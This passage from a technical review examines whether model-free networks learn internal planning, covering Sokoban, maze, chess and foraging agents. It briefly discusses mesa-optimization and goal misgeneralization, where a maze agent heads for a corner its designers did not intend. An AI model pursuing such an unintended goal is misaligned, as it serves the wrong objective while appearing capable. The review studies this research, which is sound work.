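Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the internal value differs from the training reward, though they consider the difference benign. The reward includes a penalty for every step, but the strength of a path channel doesn't reflect the length of the route. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect first. This tendency therefore comes from how the kernels extend routes, not from the values they compare. The value head probably does take length into account, by counting the active squares in the path channels.

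If this is right, the network should make some predictable mistakes. Turn kernels are weaker than straight ones, so the network might choose a longer, straighter route over a shorter, winding one. It might also choose a short box route even if the agent has to walk a long way to get behind the box, because the penalty applies to walking too, but the comparison between box routes leaves walking out. These predictions are uncertain, since the network sometimes switches between boxes in a way that reduces walking, which the known mechanism doesn't explain.

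Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer depends on the definition. The slides define optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. If partial routes count as plans and activation strength as the criterion, the DRC qualifies, at least when it finds a route for a single box. Hubinger and colleagues also require the system to represent its objective explicitly. Such an objective is hard to identify in the DRC, and no component found so far scores finished plans. The path channels show how well a route is doing, the target channels show where boxes should go, and the rule that a route should connect the two is spread across the kernels.

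This requirement is arguably too strict for any network that wasn't built like a conventional program, but without something like it, the term covers very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier FAR AI project, studied a network that can connect any two points in a maze. It calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but adds that the network's range of goals is too limited to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The DRC has a harder task, but its known goals are almost as narrow, because its kernels build routes between boxes and targets.

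A more convincing test would change only the objective inside the network. For example, a researcher could edit the channels that mark targets so that they marked an ordinary floor square instead. If the existing kernels then built a workable route to that square and the agent delivered a box there, the network would represent its goal separately from the process that pursues it. If the plan failed, the goal would be built into the kernels themselves, and the agent would not be a "mesa-optimizer" in the strict sense.

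## Recurrent networks trained on mazes

Mazes are simpler than Sokoban for studying how a recurrent network looks for a path, because the network doesn't also have to decide which box to push first. Researchers have trained networks on mazes in two ways. In supervised learning, the training algorithm compares the network's output with a drawing of the correct path. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through the maze and earns a reward at the goal, without being shown a path. Only the reward-trained agents bear directly on whether model-free learning produces lookahead. The supervised networks show what a network can do by repeating one operation, and how the choice of training mazes affects the method it learns.

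### One block, repeated

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (*Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, 2021) trained networks on 50,000 small mazes and tested them on larger ones. Each training maze is an image of 9×9 pixels, which leaves room for a 5×5 grid of cells and the walls between them. The network outputs an image that marks the path from start to goal, and an answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right. A first layer turns the maze into a grid of features. A block of four convolutional layers processes this grid repeatedly with the same weights, and a few final layers turn the result into the answer. The network can run on larger mazes because convolutional layers work on a maze of any size, and the block can repeat more times than it did in training.

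For comparison, the researchers trained feedforward networks of the same depth, in which every block has its own weights. With 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 29.7 per cent of 13×13 mazes and the feedforward networks solved 22.5 per cent. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations of the block solved about half of these mazes, and could solve more than 70 per cent when run for five extra iterations. Thinking steps similarly help a DRC on harder Sokoban levels.

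Running the network for longer could also make a correct answer wrong. In one maze, the network had two candidate routes after four iterations and the correct path after seven, but by the ninth a few pixels were wrong again. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues call this decline "overthinking" and make two changes to prevent it.

One change, "recall", feeds the original maze back into the block at every iteration, so the network can't lose track of the problem. The DRC has something similar, because the encoded board goes to every layer at every tick. The other change is to the training loss. The network first runs for a random number of iterations from which it learns nothing. It then continues from that half-finished state for another random number, and the training algorithm scores only the result. This "progressive loss" teaches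 the block to improve whatever state it receives, and discourages it from learning steps that work only at, say, the fifth iteration. If φ is the grid of features, x the maze and r the block, then

```
φ_k  = r( φ_(k−1), x )
loss = (1 − α) × L_full + α × L_progressive
```

where L_full is the usual loss after a complete run of 30 iterations. For mazes, an α of just 0.01 worked best. The table gives each network's best accuracy at any number of iterations, after training only on 9×9 mazes.

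| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward | 38.2% | 0% |
| Repeated block | 85.6% | 0% |
| Repeated block, progressive loss | 86.1% | 0% |
| Repeated block, recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Repeated block, recall and progressive loss | 99.9% | 97.3% |

The best networks needed almost 1,000 iterations on the 59×59 mazes. They also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 pixels, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 iterations.

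Bansal and colleagues also ran networks for 50 iterations on one maze, then replaced their features with those from a different maze. Networks without recall never recovered, but those with recall returned to the maze in their input and solved at least 97 per cent of the 13×13 test mazes. Evidently, networks with recall derive the path from the maze itself and can start from almost any state.

A preliminary experiment supports Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that penalties on computation time discourage general procedures. To penalize run time, Bansal and colleagues trained networks with a loss that weighted errors at later iterations more heavily. These networks solved more than 99 per cent of their training mazes and 93.8 per cent of 33×33 mazes, but no 59×59 mazes.

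### Filling dead ends

A network that solves mazes hundreds of times larger than its training mazes must have learned some general procedure, but the procedure need not be a search for the shortest path. The training mazes have no loops, so only one path connects any two squares. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* retrained the network of Bansal and colleagues and plotted its output at each iteration on a 33×33 maze. The plots suggest that the network marks the start and goal as positive and every dead end as negative, then spreads these marks along the corridors. A junction stays unmarked until only one of its branches is undecided. If all the other branches are negative, the junction becomes negative too, and the mark spreads further.

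This procedure is a known algorithm called dead-end filling. It repeatedly fills in any open square, other than the start and goal, that has only one open neighbour. In a maze without loops, only the path from start to goal remains. The algorithm fails on the level below because the level has a loop. S is the start and G is the goal.

```
maze         dead ends filled   distances from S
#########    #########          #########
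###   ###    ###   ###          ###456###
### # ###    ### # ###          ###3#5###
#S     G#    #S     G#          #S12345G#
### #####    #########          ###3#####
### #####    #########          ###4#####
#########    #########          #########
```

The corridor at the bottom is a dead end, so the algorithm fills its last square and then the one above. It then stops, because every square on the loop has at least two open neighbours. The result marks both the direct route of six steps and the detour of ten. A breadth-first search correctly marks only the direct route. It labels each square with its distance from the start until it reaches the goal after six steps, then traces the route back from the goal through the squares labelled 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. It leaves out the detour because the square where the detour rejoins the corridor already has the label 4.

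In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) used such differences to test what the networks had learned. They studied DT-Net, their name for Bansal and colleagues' network, and PI-Net, which other researchers had trained to reach the same final state from different starting points. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99. But its accuracy fell rapidly when the mazes contained loops, and running it for more than 30 iterations didn't help. PI-Net's accuracy fell in almost the same way.

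DT-Net made the mistakes that dead-end filling would make, leaving the loops in its answer. Its output matched the algorithm's on 98.8 per cent of 143,000 mazes, which varied in size and number of loops. PI-Net's answers often looked similar, but with pieces of the path missing.

In the training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, the networks also stopped matching dead-end filling, which would still have solved these mazes. DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent and PI-Net's from 100 to 94 per cent. DT-Net may have learned to identify the start partly by its single exit, which would work throughout training but fail when the start had more than one. Because a network can solve a maze of 99×99 pixels and still fail a 9×9 one whose start has two exits, success on larger mazes is weaker evidence of a general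 method than it seems.

Dead-end filling finds the path only by removing everything else. It involves little lookahead, since it never generates a candidate path or predicts where a move would lead. It still resembles the way the DRC prunes blocked branches from its plan, but the DRC can also choose between two open routes, where dead-end filling would keep both.

### More varied mazes, worse extrapolation

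Knutson and colleagues added loops to the training mazes because the lack of loops seemed to explain the failures. They kept the size at 9×9 and opened each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with probability p. They trained a 30-layer feedforward network, new copies of DT-Net, and IT-Net, a simpler replacement for PI-Net.

Raising p from zero to 0.01 greatly improved DT-Net's overall accuracy on test mazes with many different sizes and numbers of loops. A loop-free 9×9 maze has 16 walls that could open in this way, so only about 15 per cent of training mazes would have gained a loop. Apparently, a small share of mazes on which dead-end filling fails was enough to make the network learn a different method.

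As p rose further, overall accuracy improved, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues couldn't match these networks' answers to any known algorithm. The networks trained on mazes without loops had behaved much more like an algorithm, though one that was wrong for mazes with loops.

This complicates the argument that variety favours general procedures. The original 50,000 mazes had many layouts, but none required the network to compare two routes. Loops added that requirement, and the network stopped using the simple rule without learning an equally reliable replacement. Comparing routes is also harder to extend to large mazes than filling dead ends, because the network must track distances longer than any in its training mazes. A wider range of sizes might have helped, but this experiment didn't vary size.

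DT-Net and IT-Net have different designs and training methods but generalized about equally well, so Knutson and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the mazes matters more than the choice of network. That may hold for these two networks, which both repeat a block. But when Guez and colleagues trained very different networks on the same Sokoban levels, the design made a large difference.

Bansal and colleagues thought their network extrapolated because it settled into a fixed point, a state that further iterations leave unchanged. Knutson and colleagues found that settling is not necessary for a correct answer, since DT-Net usually ends up alternating between two states that both produce the correct path. Settling does not guarantee a correct answer either, since PI-Net always settled at a fixed point but solved fewer of the large mazes.

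Some later work still aims for more stable iteration. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) limits how much the repeated block can amplify differences between states, which guarantees convergence and made training more reliable with far fewer parameters. *DART* (2026) keeps the network's design but changes the training, on the view that the main difficulty is that wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. However, a convergence guarantee doesn't solve the problem with loops, because dead-end filling also converges, and in the example above it reaches the wrong answer.

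### Small recursive models on hard mazes

In 2025, Wang and colleagues revived interest in repeated computation with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a supervised network with two modules. A fast module updates several times for each update of a slow one, and the network reads its answer from the slow module's state. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network that keeps a current answer y and a working state z. Given the puzzle x, it revises the working state six times and then the answer:

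```
repeat 6 times:  z = net(x, y, z)
then:            y = net(y, z)
```

TRM runs this sequence three times per step and takes up to 16 steps. Each later step starts from the states the previous one ended with, and the answer is scored after every step during training.

The usual maze test for these models is Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes whose shortest paths are all longer than 110. It has only 1,000 mazes for training, each in eight rotated or reflected versions, and 1,000 for testing. HRM, with 27 million parameters, reproduced the stored path exactly in 74.5 per cent of test mazes, and TRM, with seven million, did so in 85.3 per cent. A network of HRM's size that predicted the path in a single pass scored zero.

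TRM could easily have memorized its training mazes. At two bits per step, 1,000 paths of 110 steps take 220,000 bits, and its seven million 32-bit parameters can hold about a thousand times as much. It nonetheless learned something that works on new mazes. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' point that a few long problems can favour a general procedure as well as many short ones can. It is weaker evidence about agents like the DRC, which did badly with 1,000 levels, because they have to discover solutions for themselves, while each maze in Maze-Hard comes with the right answer for all 900 squares.

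The published scores also understate what the models can do. Unlike the mazes of Schwarzschild and colleagues, a maze in Maze-Hard can have between 10,000 and ten billion equally short paths, according to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), but the test accepts only the one stored as the answer. When *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) counted any shortest path as correct, its model solved 94.07 per cent of the mazes. The models in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* solved an average of 98.9 to 99.9 per cent of mazes with a single shortest path, even with as few as 9,000 parameters, though these averages leave out unsuccessful training runs.

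These models can connect two points in a maze with loops but are less reliable at judging whether a connection is the shortest. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) examined all 36 failures of a related model over six test runs of 1,000 mazes each. In three, the model ran out of time, and in 31 it drew a path that reached the goal but was too long, usually by two steps. One answer failed to reach the goal. The part of the model that should detect errors didn't flag these answers, presumably because each square looks fine on its own and the mistake shows up only when whole routes are compared. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) ran TRM many times with added noise and found that, on mazes, picking the most common answer worked better than picking the one the network rated most likely to be correct.

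### What the repeated passes contribute

On mazes, the models mostly find the solution early instead of extending a path a little at each of their 16 steps. HRM nearly always finds it in the first few steps, according to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), and Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the same for TRM in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the hidden state changes and found that on mazes the change dropped most sharply after the first step, whereas on sudoku puzzles it faded over several steps.

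A single step still involves a lot of computation, equivalent to 24 layers in HRM and 42 in TRM. These models also use attention, which lets every square exchange information with every other square in one layer, while a DRC's filters reach only adjacent squares. In principle, a network could join short stretches of corridor into longer ones, doubling their length each round, so seven rounds would cover a path of 128 steps. Nobody has shown that HRM or TRM does this, but it would explain how a long path can appear so quickly.

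Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, looked for where HRM stores the path. Blanking the slow module's state at every step reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points, and blanking the fast module's state reduced it by 8.5. But the fast module mattered more when they inserted the state from a different maze. From the fourth step onwards, replacing the fast state this way made 43 to 56 per cent of valid paths invalid, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final step. They conclude that the fast state holds the path while the network works on it, and that the slow state matters most when the network outputs its answer.

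The division into two modules may not be essential for mazes. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced TRM's two states with a single state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly. The new model did as well as TRM on Maze-Hard with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes on HRM's states. The probes predicted with about 95 per cent accuracy whether the network's answer connected the start to the goal. Yet removing a probe's direction from the states affected the answer no more than removing a random one. In the DRC, by contrast, edits along the probes' directions often changed the agent's route. This may be partly because the DRC probes predicted which way a box would move from one square, which an agent can act on, while the HRM probes predicted a property of the whole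 answer. HRM may also spread the path over so many directions that removing one has little effect.

### An agent trained by reward

Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, adapted HRM to reinforcement learning. Their agent has about 540,000 parameters, starts from random weights and never sees a correct path. It estimates the value of moving in each of four directions, and training pulls the estimate for the chosen move towards

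```
r + 0.95 × (highest estimated value of any move from the next position)
```

where r is the reward just received. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for trying to walk into an obstacle. Nothing trains it to predict the next state of the maze, so the learning is model-free.

Dang and Rawlinson used two small environments in which the route to the goal can change during an episode. The first has four rooms connected by four doors, one of which is always closed. At each step, the environment has a 5 per cent chance of randomly reselecting which door is closed. The second places ten extra walls at random for each episode and adds five doors that open and close independently. In both, the agent reached the goal in about 99 per cent of episodes, and its average route of about ten steps was close to the shortest possible.

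Success in the four rooms alone would be weak evidence of lookahead. The grid has 121 squares, so there are fewer than 60,000 combinations of agent position, goal and closed door, and the agent might learn a good move for each. Dang and Rawlinson added the random mazes for this reason. Success there shows the agent can handle new layouts, but the researchers didn't vary the number of training mazes, so the result doesn't show how much variety the agent needed.

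The HRM-Agent paper also compares two ways of starting each move. In the "carry" version, the hidden state continues from the previous move, and in the "reset" version, it returns to the same random starting values. In the random mazes, the carry version learned faster in four of five training runs. HRM-Agent could reuse its earlier state even though no learning signal passes from one move to the next to directly train it to store something useful there. A DRC's training signals, by contrast, pass back through 20 moves.

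To find out what the state contains, Dang and Rawlinson measured how far it was from its final value at each pass within a move. With the carry version, the state started closer to its final value, and in the random mazes it settled faster. It started further away when a door had just changed. They take this as evidence that the state represents a path to the goal, which the agent keeps until something changes and then revises.

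But almost any useful state would behave like this. Two consecutive views of the maze are nearly identical, so a state that merely described the maze would also need little revision, and would need more if a door had moved. The state could also hold a map of each square's distance from the goal, like the map of distances from the start that the breadth-first search produced in the example. The agent could then step from any square to a neighbour with a lower number, without representing a sequence of moves. Such a map would not be a plan, although computing it would be a form of lookahead.

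A more specific test would compare doors that close on the agent's route with doors that close elsewhere, because a state that held only a path should change much more in the first case. Dang and Rawlinson acknowledge that they grouped all door changes together. They also didn't train probes to decode the path or edit the state to redirect the agent. HRM-Agent shows that a recurrent network can learn from reward alone to find its way through changing mazes, and that carrying its state forward saves computation. The evidence that it holds a path is much weaker than the evidence that the DRC does.

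### A maze agent with the wrong goal

A reward-trained agent can also do well on new mazes without memory. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on modified Procgen games, including a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents in detail. The agent, a feedforward network with 3.5 million parameters, was trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes, where the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 squares at the top right.

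This agent learned to find its way through new mazes, but when the cheese is not in the top right corner, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues found channels that track the position of the cheese, and they could partly steer the agent by editing them. The agent therefore represents at least one of the places it heads for. They were studying its goals, however, and their findings don't show that it also represents a route to them.

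An agent without memory can't explore a branch, find it blocked and remember to avoid it. Apart from random variation, it behaves the same way each time it returns to a square, so to succeed it has to choose the right branch from the picture alone. Its layers might fill dead ends, compute distances or recognize familiar arrangements of walls. Solving new mazes doesn't show which of these it does, just as success on ordinary Sokoban levels didn't show that the simpler networks looked ahead.

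Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's attraction to the corner as goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent bumps into walls or gets lost. Planning ahead would not prevent goal misgeneralization, because even a perfect planner could still plan a route to the wrong place.

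Knutson and colleagues suggest that the supervised maze networks may have the same problem, because they learned to remove dead ends when the intended task was to find the shortest path. This description fits DT-Net's answers on mazes with loops, where it correctly reproduces the result of dead-end filling. It fits less well when the start has several exits. Removing dead ends would still give the right answer there, but DT-Net fails, which looks more like an ordinary failure of capability.

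In both cases, the training mazes varied in many ways, but not in the way that would have distinguished between two solutions. An agent trained on a hundred thousand layouts learns little about whether to prefer the cheese or the corner if the cheese is always near the corner. Langosco and colleagues found that more diverse training could reduce the problem if it helped the agent tell the reward apart from whatever usually accompanied it.

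How often such levels occur also matters. Suppose an agent always goes to the corner, and this earns nothing in one maze out of 1,000 and full reward in the rest. Its average reward is 0.1 per cent below the maximum, so training on randomly generated mazes does little to change its behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on regret instead, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earns there. The maze where the corner is wrong has the largest regret, so a method that minimizes the worst case has to change what the agent does in that maze. In generated grid worlds, agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal. Current regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for.

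## Tests in other environments and other kinds of network

Nearly all the evidence for a plan inside a reward-trained agent comes from one kind of network, the DRC, playing one game, Sokoban. The DRC's repeated ticks and board-shaped memory suit Sokoban, which is fully visible and predictable. These features of the network and the game probably make planning easier to learn and certainly make a plan easier to find. Researchers have since removed most of them, though rarely more than one or two at a time.

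### Without repeated ticks

DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once per move, so apart from its board-shaped memory it is an ordinary recurrent network. Bush and colleagues trained one for 100 million steps. It solved 94.2 per cent of new levels, and five thinking steps let it solve another 5.3 per cent of medium levels. Probes found the same two maps as in DRC(3,3), but only in the later layers, with box pushes in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own moves in layers 8 and 9. The maps became more accurate over the five thinking steps. Edits along the probes' directions also redirected the agent, but they had to be four times as strong as in DRC(3,3), and the plan took more moves to form.

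They also trained DRC(1,9), which repeats a single layer nine times. Both agents compute nine layers per move, so five thinking steps add 45 layer computations for each. DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8 per cent more medium levels with this extra computation. Its maps also improved during the extra ticks, and editing the maps changed its behaviour, so it shows the same signs of planning. But it was a weaker player, solving 84.9 per cent of new levels. Evidently an agent can form a plan without repeated ticks, and having many ticks doesn't guarantee that extra time will help much.

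In the smallest network, DRC(1,1), Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan grew longer and more accurate during thinking steps, and that the agent then made fewer greedy first pushes. It is unclear how complete the plan is, because a caption in their paper gives the F1 score of the network's box probe as 60 per cent instead of 72.3.

All of these networks have separate memory for each square. The flat LSTM, which does not, did not benefit from thinking steps, and neither team reports probing a network of that kind. The layout of the memory may matter more than the number of ticks.

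### Without memory between moves

A ResNet has no hidden state to carry forward. The difference from a DRC is

```
DRC:     state = f(previous state, board),   move = g(state)
ResNet:  move = F(board)
```

A ResNet is a long chain of blocks, each of which adds something to the output of the one before. An early block could encode a rough route and later blocks could correct it, much as a DRC does from tick to tick, so a ResNet can hold a plan. But thinking steps can't help it, because it repeats the same calculation and gets the same answer each time it receives the same board. Pacing can't help either, because a ResNet that always picks its top-rated move and returns to an earlier board will make the same moves again until time runs out.

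Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of two convolutional layers each, or 48 layers per move. The accuracy of one-square probes peaked at about the tenth block for box pushes and about the sixteenth for the agent's moves. The network seems to work out the boxes' routes first and then how the agent should walk, as the DRC also appears to do. In one level, the plan decoded from the first block sent two boxes to the same target, and the plans from later blocks sent one of them elsewhere. The researchers show decoded plans for four levels, and by the tenth block two of those plans would have solved their level.

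Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet has nine blocks. A probe that read all its layers at once predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent, and it found about 80 per cent of moves 50 steps ahead. Probes of single layers had F1 scores of at most 63.9 per cent, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. As expected, the plan was no better after several moves than at the start.

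The introduction to their paper describes this plan as causal, but the appendix reports only how well the probes predict. The evidence that a ResNet uses its plan therefore comes from Bush and colleagues, who redirected their ResNet with the same kind of edit as before, again four times as strong. The edits worked very well in the first block, even though probes were more accurate in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the first block drafts the plan and the others refine it. But activations in the first block have had little processing, so editing them may instead work like changing the picture of the board, which could redirect the agent even if that block contained no plan.

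If ResNets also plan, a DRC's advantage over them on hard levels may reflect only the value of continuing a plan from one move to the next, rather than the value of planning itself.

### A chess network that learned from search

The best-known evidence of lookahead in a feedforward network comes from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a tree search, but they used the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

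An earlier Leela network played games using Monte Carlo tree search, and this network learned to imitate the results rather than learning from reward by trial and error. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the policy learns to match how often the search visited each move, and the value estimate the result of the game. A newer Leela network learned in the same way, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). The training data therefore contain the conclusions of a search, but not the lines of play that led to them. Results from these chess networks can show that a network is able to look ahead within a single pass, but not that it would learn to do so from reward alone.

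Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each has one winning line of three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. They then changed a small detail of each position, such as a single piece, and copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying had little effect at most squares, but copying the tenth layer's activations at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

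They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. A simple probe given the first move's landing square predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network.

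Together, these results are good evidence that a future move affects the present choice. They don't show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. The puzzles they chose also favour sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects are weaker in the other 17 per cent of the chosen puzzles.

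Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer lines. Probes found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, but accuracy at that distance was low. The important attention head mattered mainly when the first two moves landed on the same square, so the network uses different mechanisms in different positions. Cruz also reports that in puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This is closer to search than the earlier evidence, because both lines seem to compete for the decision. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed the network's computation differently and also describe its reasoning as parallel.

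But lookahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues checked which move the network would make if its later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. The network still represented the winning line, and interfering with that representation still made the correct move less likely.

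The late layers seem to discard the winning line because they are biased towards safe moves. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of them. The training target did not cause the errors, since the search used in training gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits when they ran it on these positions.

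A network can therefore look ahead correctly and still act on a rule of thumb. In Sokoban, the DRC also combines route-building with heuristics, so finding a good plan in its hidden state doesn't show how often the network acts on it.

### Without a predictable future

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, where, unlike in Sokoban, a plan can go out of date while the agent carries it out. The agent eats food in randomly generated 13×13 mazes while ghosts chase it. If it reaches a power pill, the ghosts flee for 20 steps and the agent can eat them. Once all the food is gone, the maze refills and new ghosts appear.

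Probing for the agent's future direction at each square had worked in Sokoban but found little here. After some experimentation, the researchers limited the label to the next 16 steps. Probes could then predict fairly well which squares the agent would visit. Predicting the direction required a probe that read nine squares instead of one. In the examples they show, the predicted squares often form a connected path towards a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of the path change from one step to the next.

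The label for the whole episode makes less sense in this game. An agent that has to eat all the food will eventually step on almost every square, and the direction in which it next enters a distant corner may depend on events hundreds of steps away. Even a very good planner would have no reason to represent that direction, so uncertainty about the future may not be the only reason the network appears to plan less far ahead.

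The probes are also weaker evidence than they were in Sokoban. The agent can only reach nearby squares within 16 steps, so a network that represented only its distance from each square would help a probe predict which squares come next. The baseline probes get only one or nine squares of the raw maze as input, which usually don't include the agent's location, so they would do worse than probes of the network even if the network had no plan. Edits could settle whether the agent follows the path that the probes decode, but Bush and colleagues report none for this game and call the results very preliminary.

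### Without a view of the whole world

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in the researchers' own game, ForageWorld, which is less like Sokoban. An agent tries to stay alive in a newly generated world of 96×96 squares and sees only the 9×11 squares around it, about 1 per cent of the world. It eats cows, which can run out in one place, drinks from lakes, sleeps and avoids predators. At each step it earns 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one below half.

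The agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. It stores 512 numbers, which are not laid out like a map. The agent trained for three billion steps with PPO, a common model-free method. In a new world, it first walked in widening loops around its starting point, then began to return to food patches by direct routes. Agents without recurrence got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

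To find out how agents choose where to return, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices between patches. Agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and slightly avoided patches where they had met predators. This shows that they weigh several past experiences, but a fixed habit such as "go back to the last place with plenty of cows" would produce much the same choices.

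The main evidence for planning is that a linear decoder could use the hidden state to predict the agent's position, relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the future and the past. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as a sign of long-range planning and memory. However, the agent usually stays fairly close to its current position. For instance, it spends about a quarter of its time asleep, when it can't move. A hidden state that contained only the present position would therefore still help a decoder predict the future one. The comparison with chance, which uses the agent's average displacement, doesn't fully remove this problem. Agents often return to their starting point, so a decoder could learn that an agent far from the start will probably soon be closer to it.

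Besides learning from reward, the network was trained with a separate error signal to report its position relative to the start. Without this signal, decoding fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large worlds. The signal concerned only the present position, so it didn't teach the network to predict the future. But the representation that the researchers take as evidence of planning did not develop from reward alone.

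One could separate planning from memory and habit by giving a second decoder the agent's present position, its recent path and the patches it has found. If the hidden state predicted the next destination much better than these inputs did, it would contain a decision the agent had already made. Editing the destination in the hidden state should then send the agent somewhere else. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no such edits, so ForageWorld shows useful memory in a generic recurrent agent but does not yet show planning.

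### Without a spatial puzzle

Psychologists have long tried to tell planning from habit by behavior alone, often with the two-step task. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave this task to a recurrent network in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*.

An agent chooses between two actions, A and B, which lead to two places, X and Y. Action A leads to X 80 per cent of the time and to Y otherwise, while B does the reverse. One place gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. These rates occasionally swap, so the agent has to find out which place is currently better.

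The interesting case is a reward after a rare transition. The agent chooses A, lands in Y and gets a reward. If X and Y were equally likely to be the better place beforehand, the chance that it is Y is now 90 per cent. A visit to Y should then pay off with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a visit to X with probability 0.18. The two actions are worth

```
A:  0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.31
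B:  0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.69
```

The agent should switch to B, even though A has just led to a reward. A simple model-free learner that repeats rewarded actions would choose A again. The table shows all four outcomes after choosing A, ignoring the small chance that the places have just swapped.

| Place reached | Reward | Value of A next | Value of B next | Best choice | Choice of the simple learner |
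| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Yes | 0.69 | 0.31 | A | A |
| X | No | 0.31 | 0.69 | B | B |
| Y | Yes | 0.31 | 0.69 | B | A |
| Y | No | 0.69 | 0.31 | A | B |

Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM with a model-free method over many episodes in which the rewards varied, then froze its weights so that it could adapt only through its hidden state. Its choices followed the pattern expected of model-based learning, even after rare transitions. They conclude that model-free training had produced a second learning procedure inside the network, which behaved as if it were model-based.

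But an agent can also make the best choices in the table by following a fixed rule, without considering where its next action will lead. The rule is to choose A after a reward at X or no reward at Y, and B otherwise. Akam, Costa and Dayan raised this problem in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), before Wang and colleagues' work. A network can extend the rule by counting evidence over several trials, still without looking ahead.

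Reversing the transitions would reveal an agent that relied on the simplest version of the rule. If A now usually led to Y, choosing A after a reward at X would earn a reward only 31 per cent of the time. However, a network trained on both arrangements could learn a rule for each, and the two rules together would still need a table of only eight entries. Such a table is a plausible alternative to planning as an explanation of behaviour in this task, but Sokoban has far too many positions for one.

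The task shows how variety can change what a network learns. If X were always the better place, always choosing A would earn a reward 74 per cent of the time, and the network would need no memory. If X and Y are each better half the time, always choosing A earns a reward only 50 per cent of the time, while the fixed rule earns one about 69 per cent of the time. With this variety, a network earns more by keeping track of recent outcomes, but it doesn't have to look ahead, because it can do this by following the fixed rule.

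### Recurrent models with planning built in

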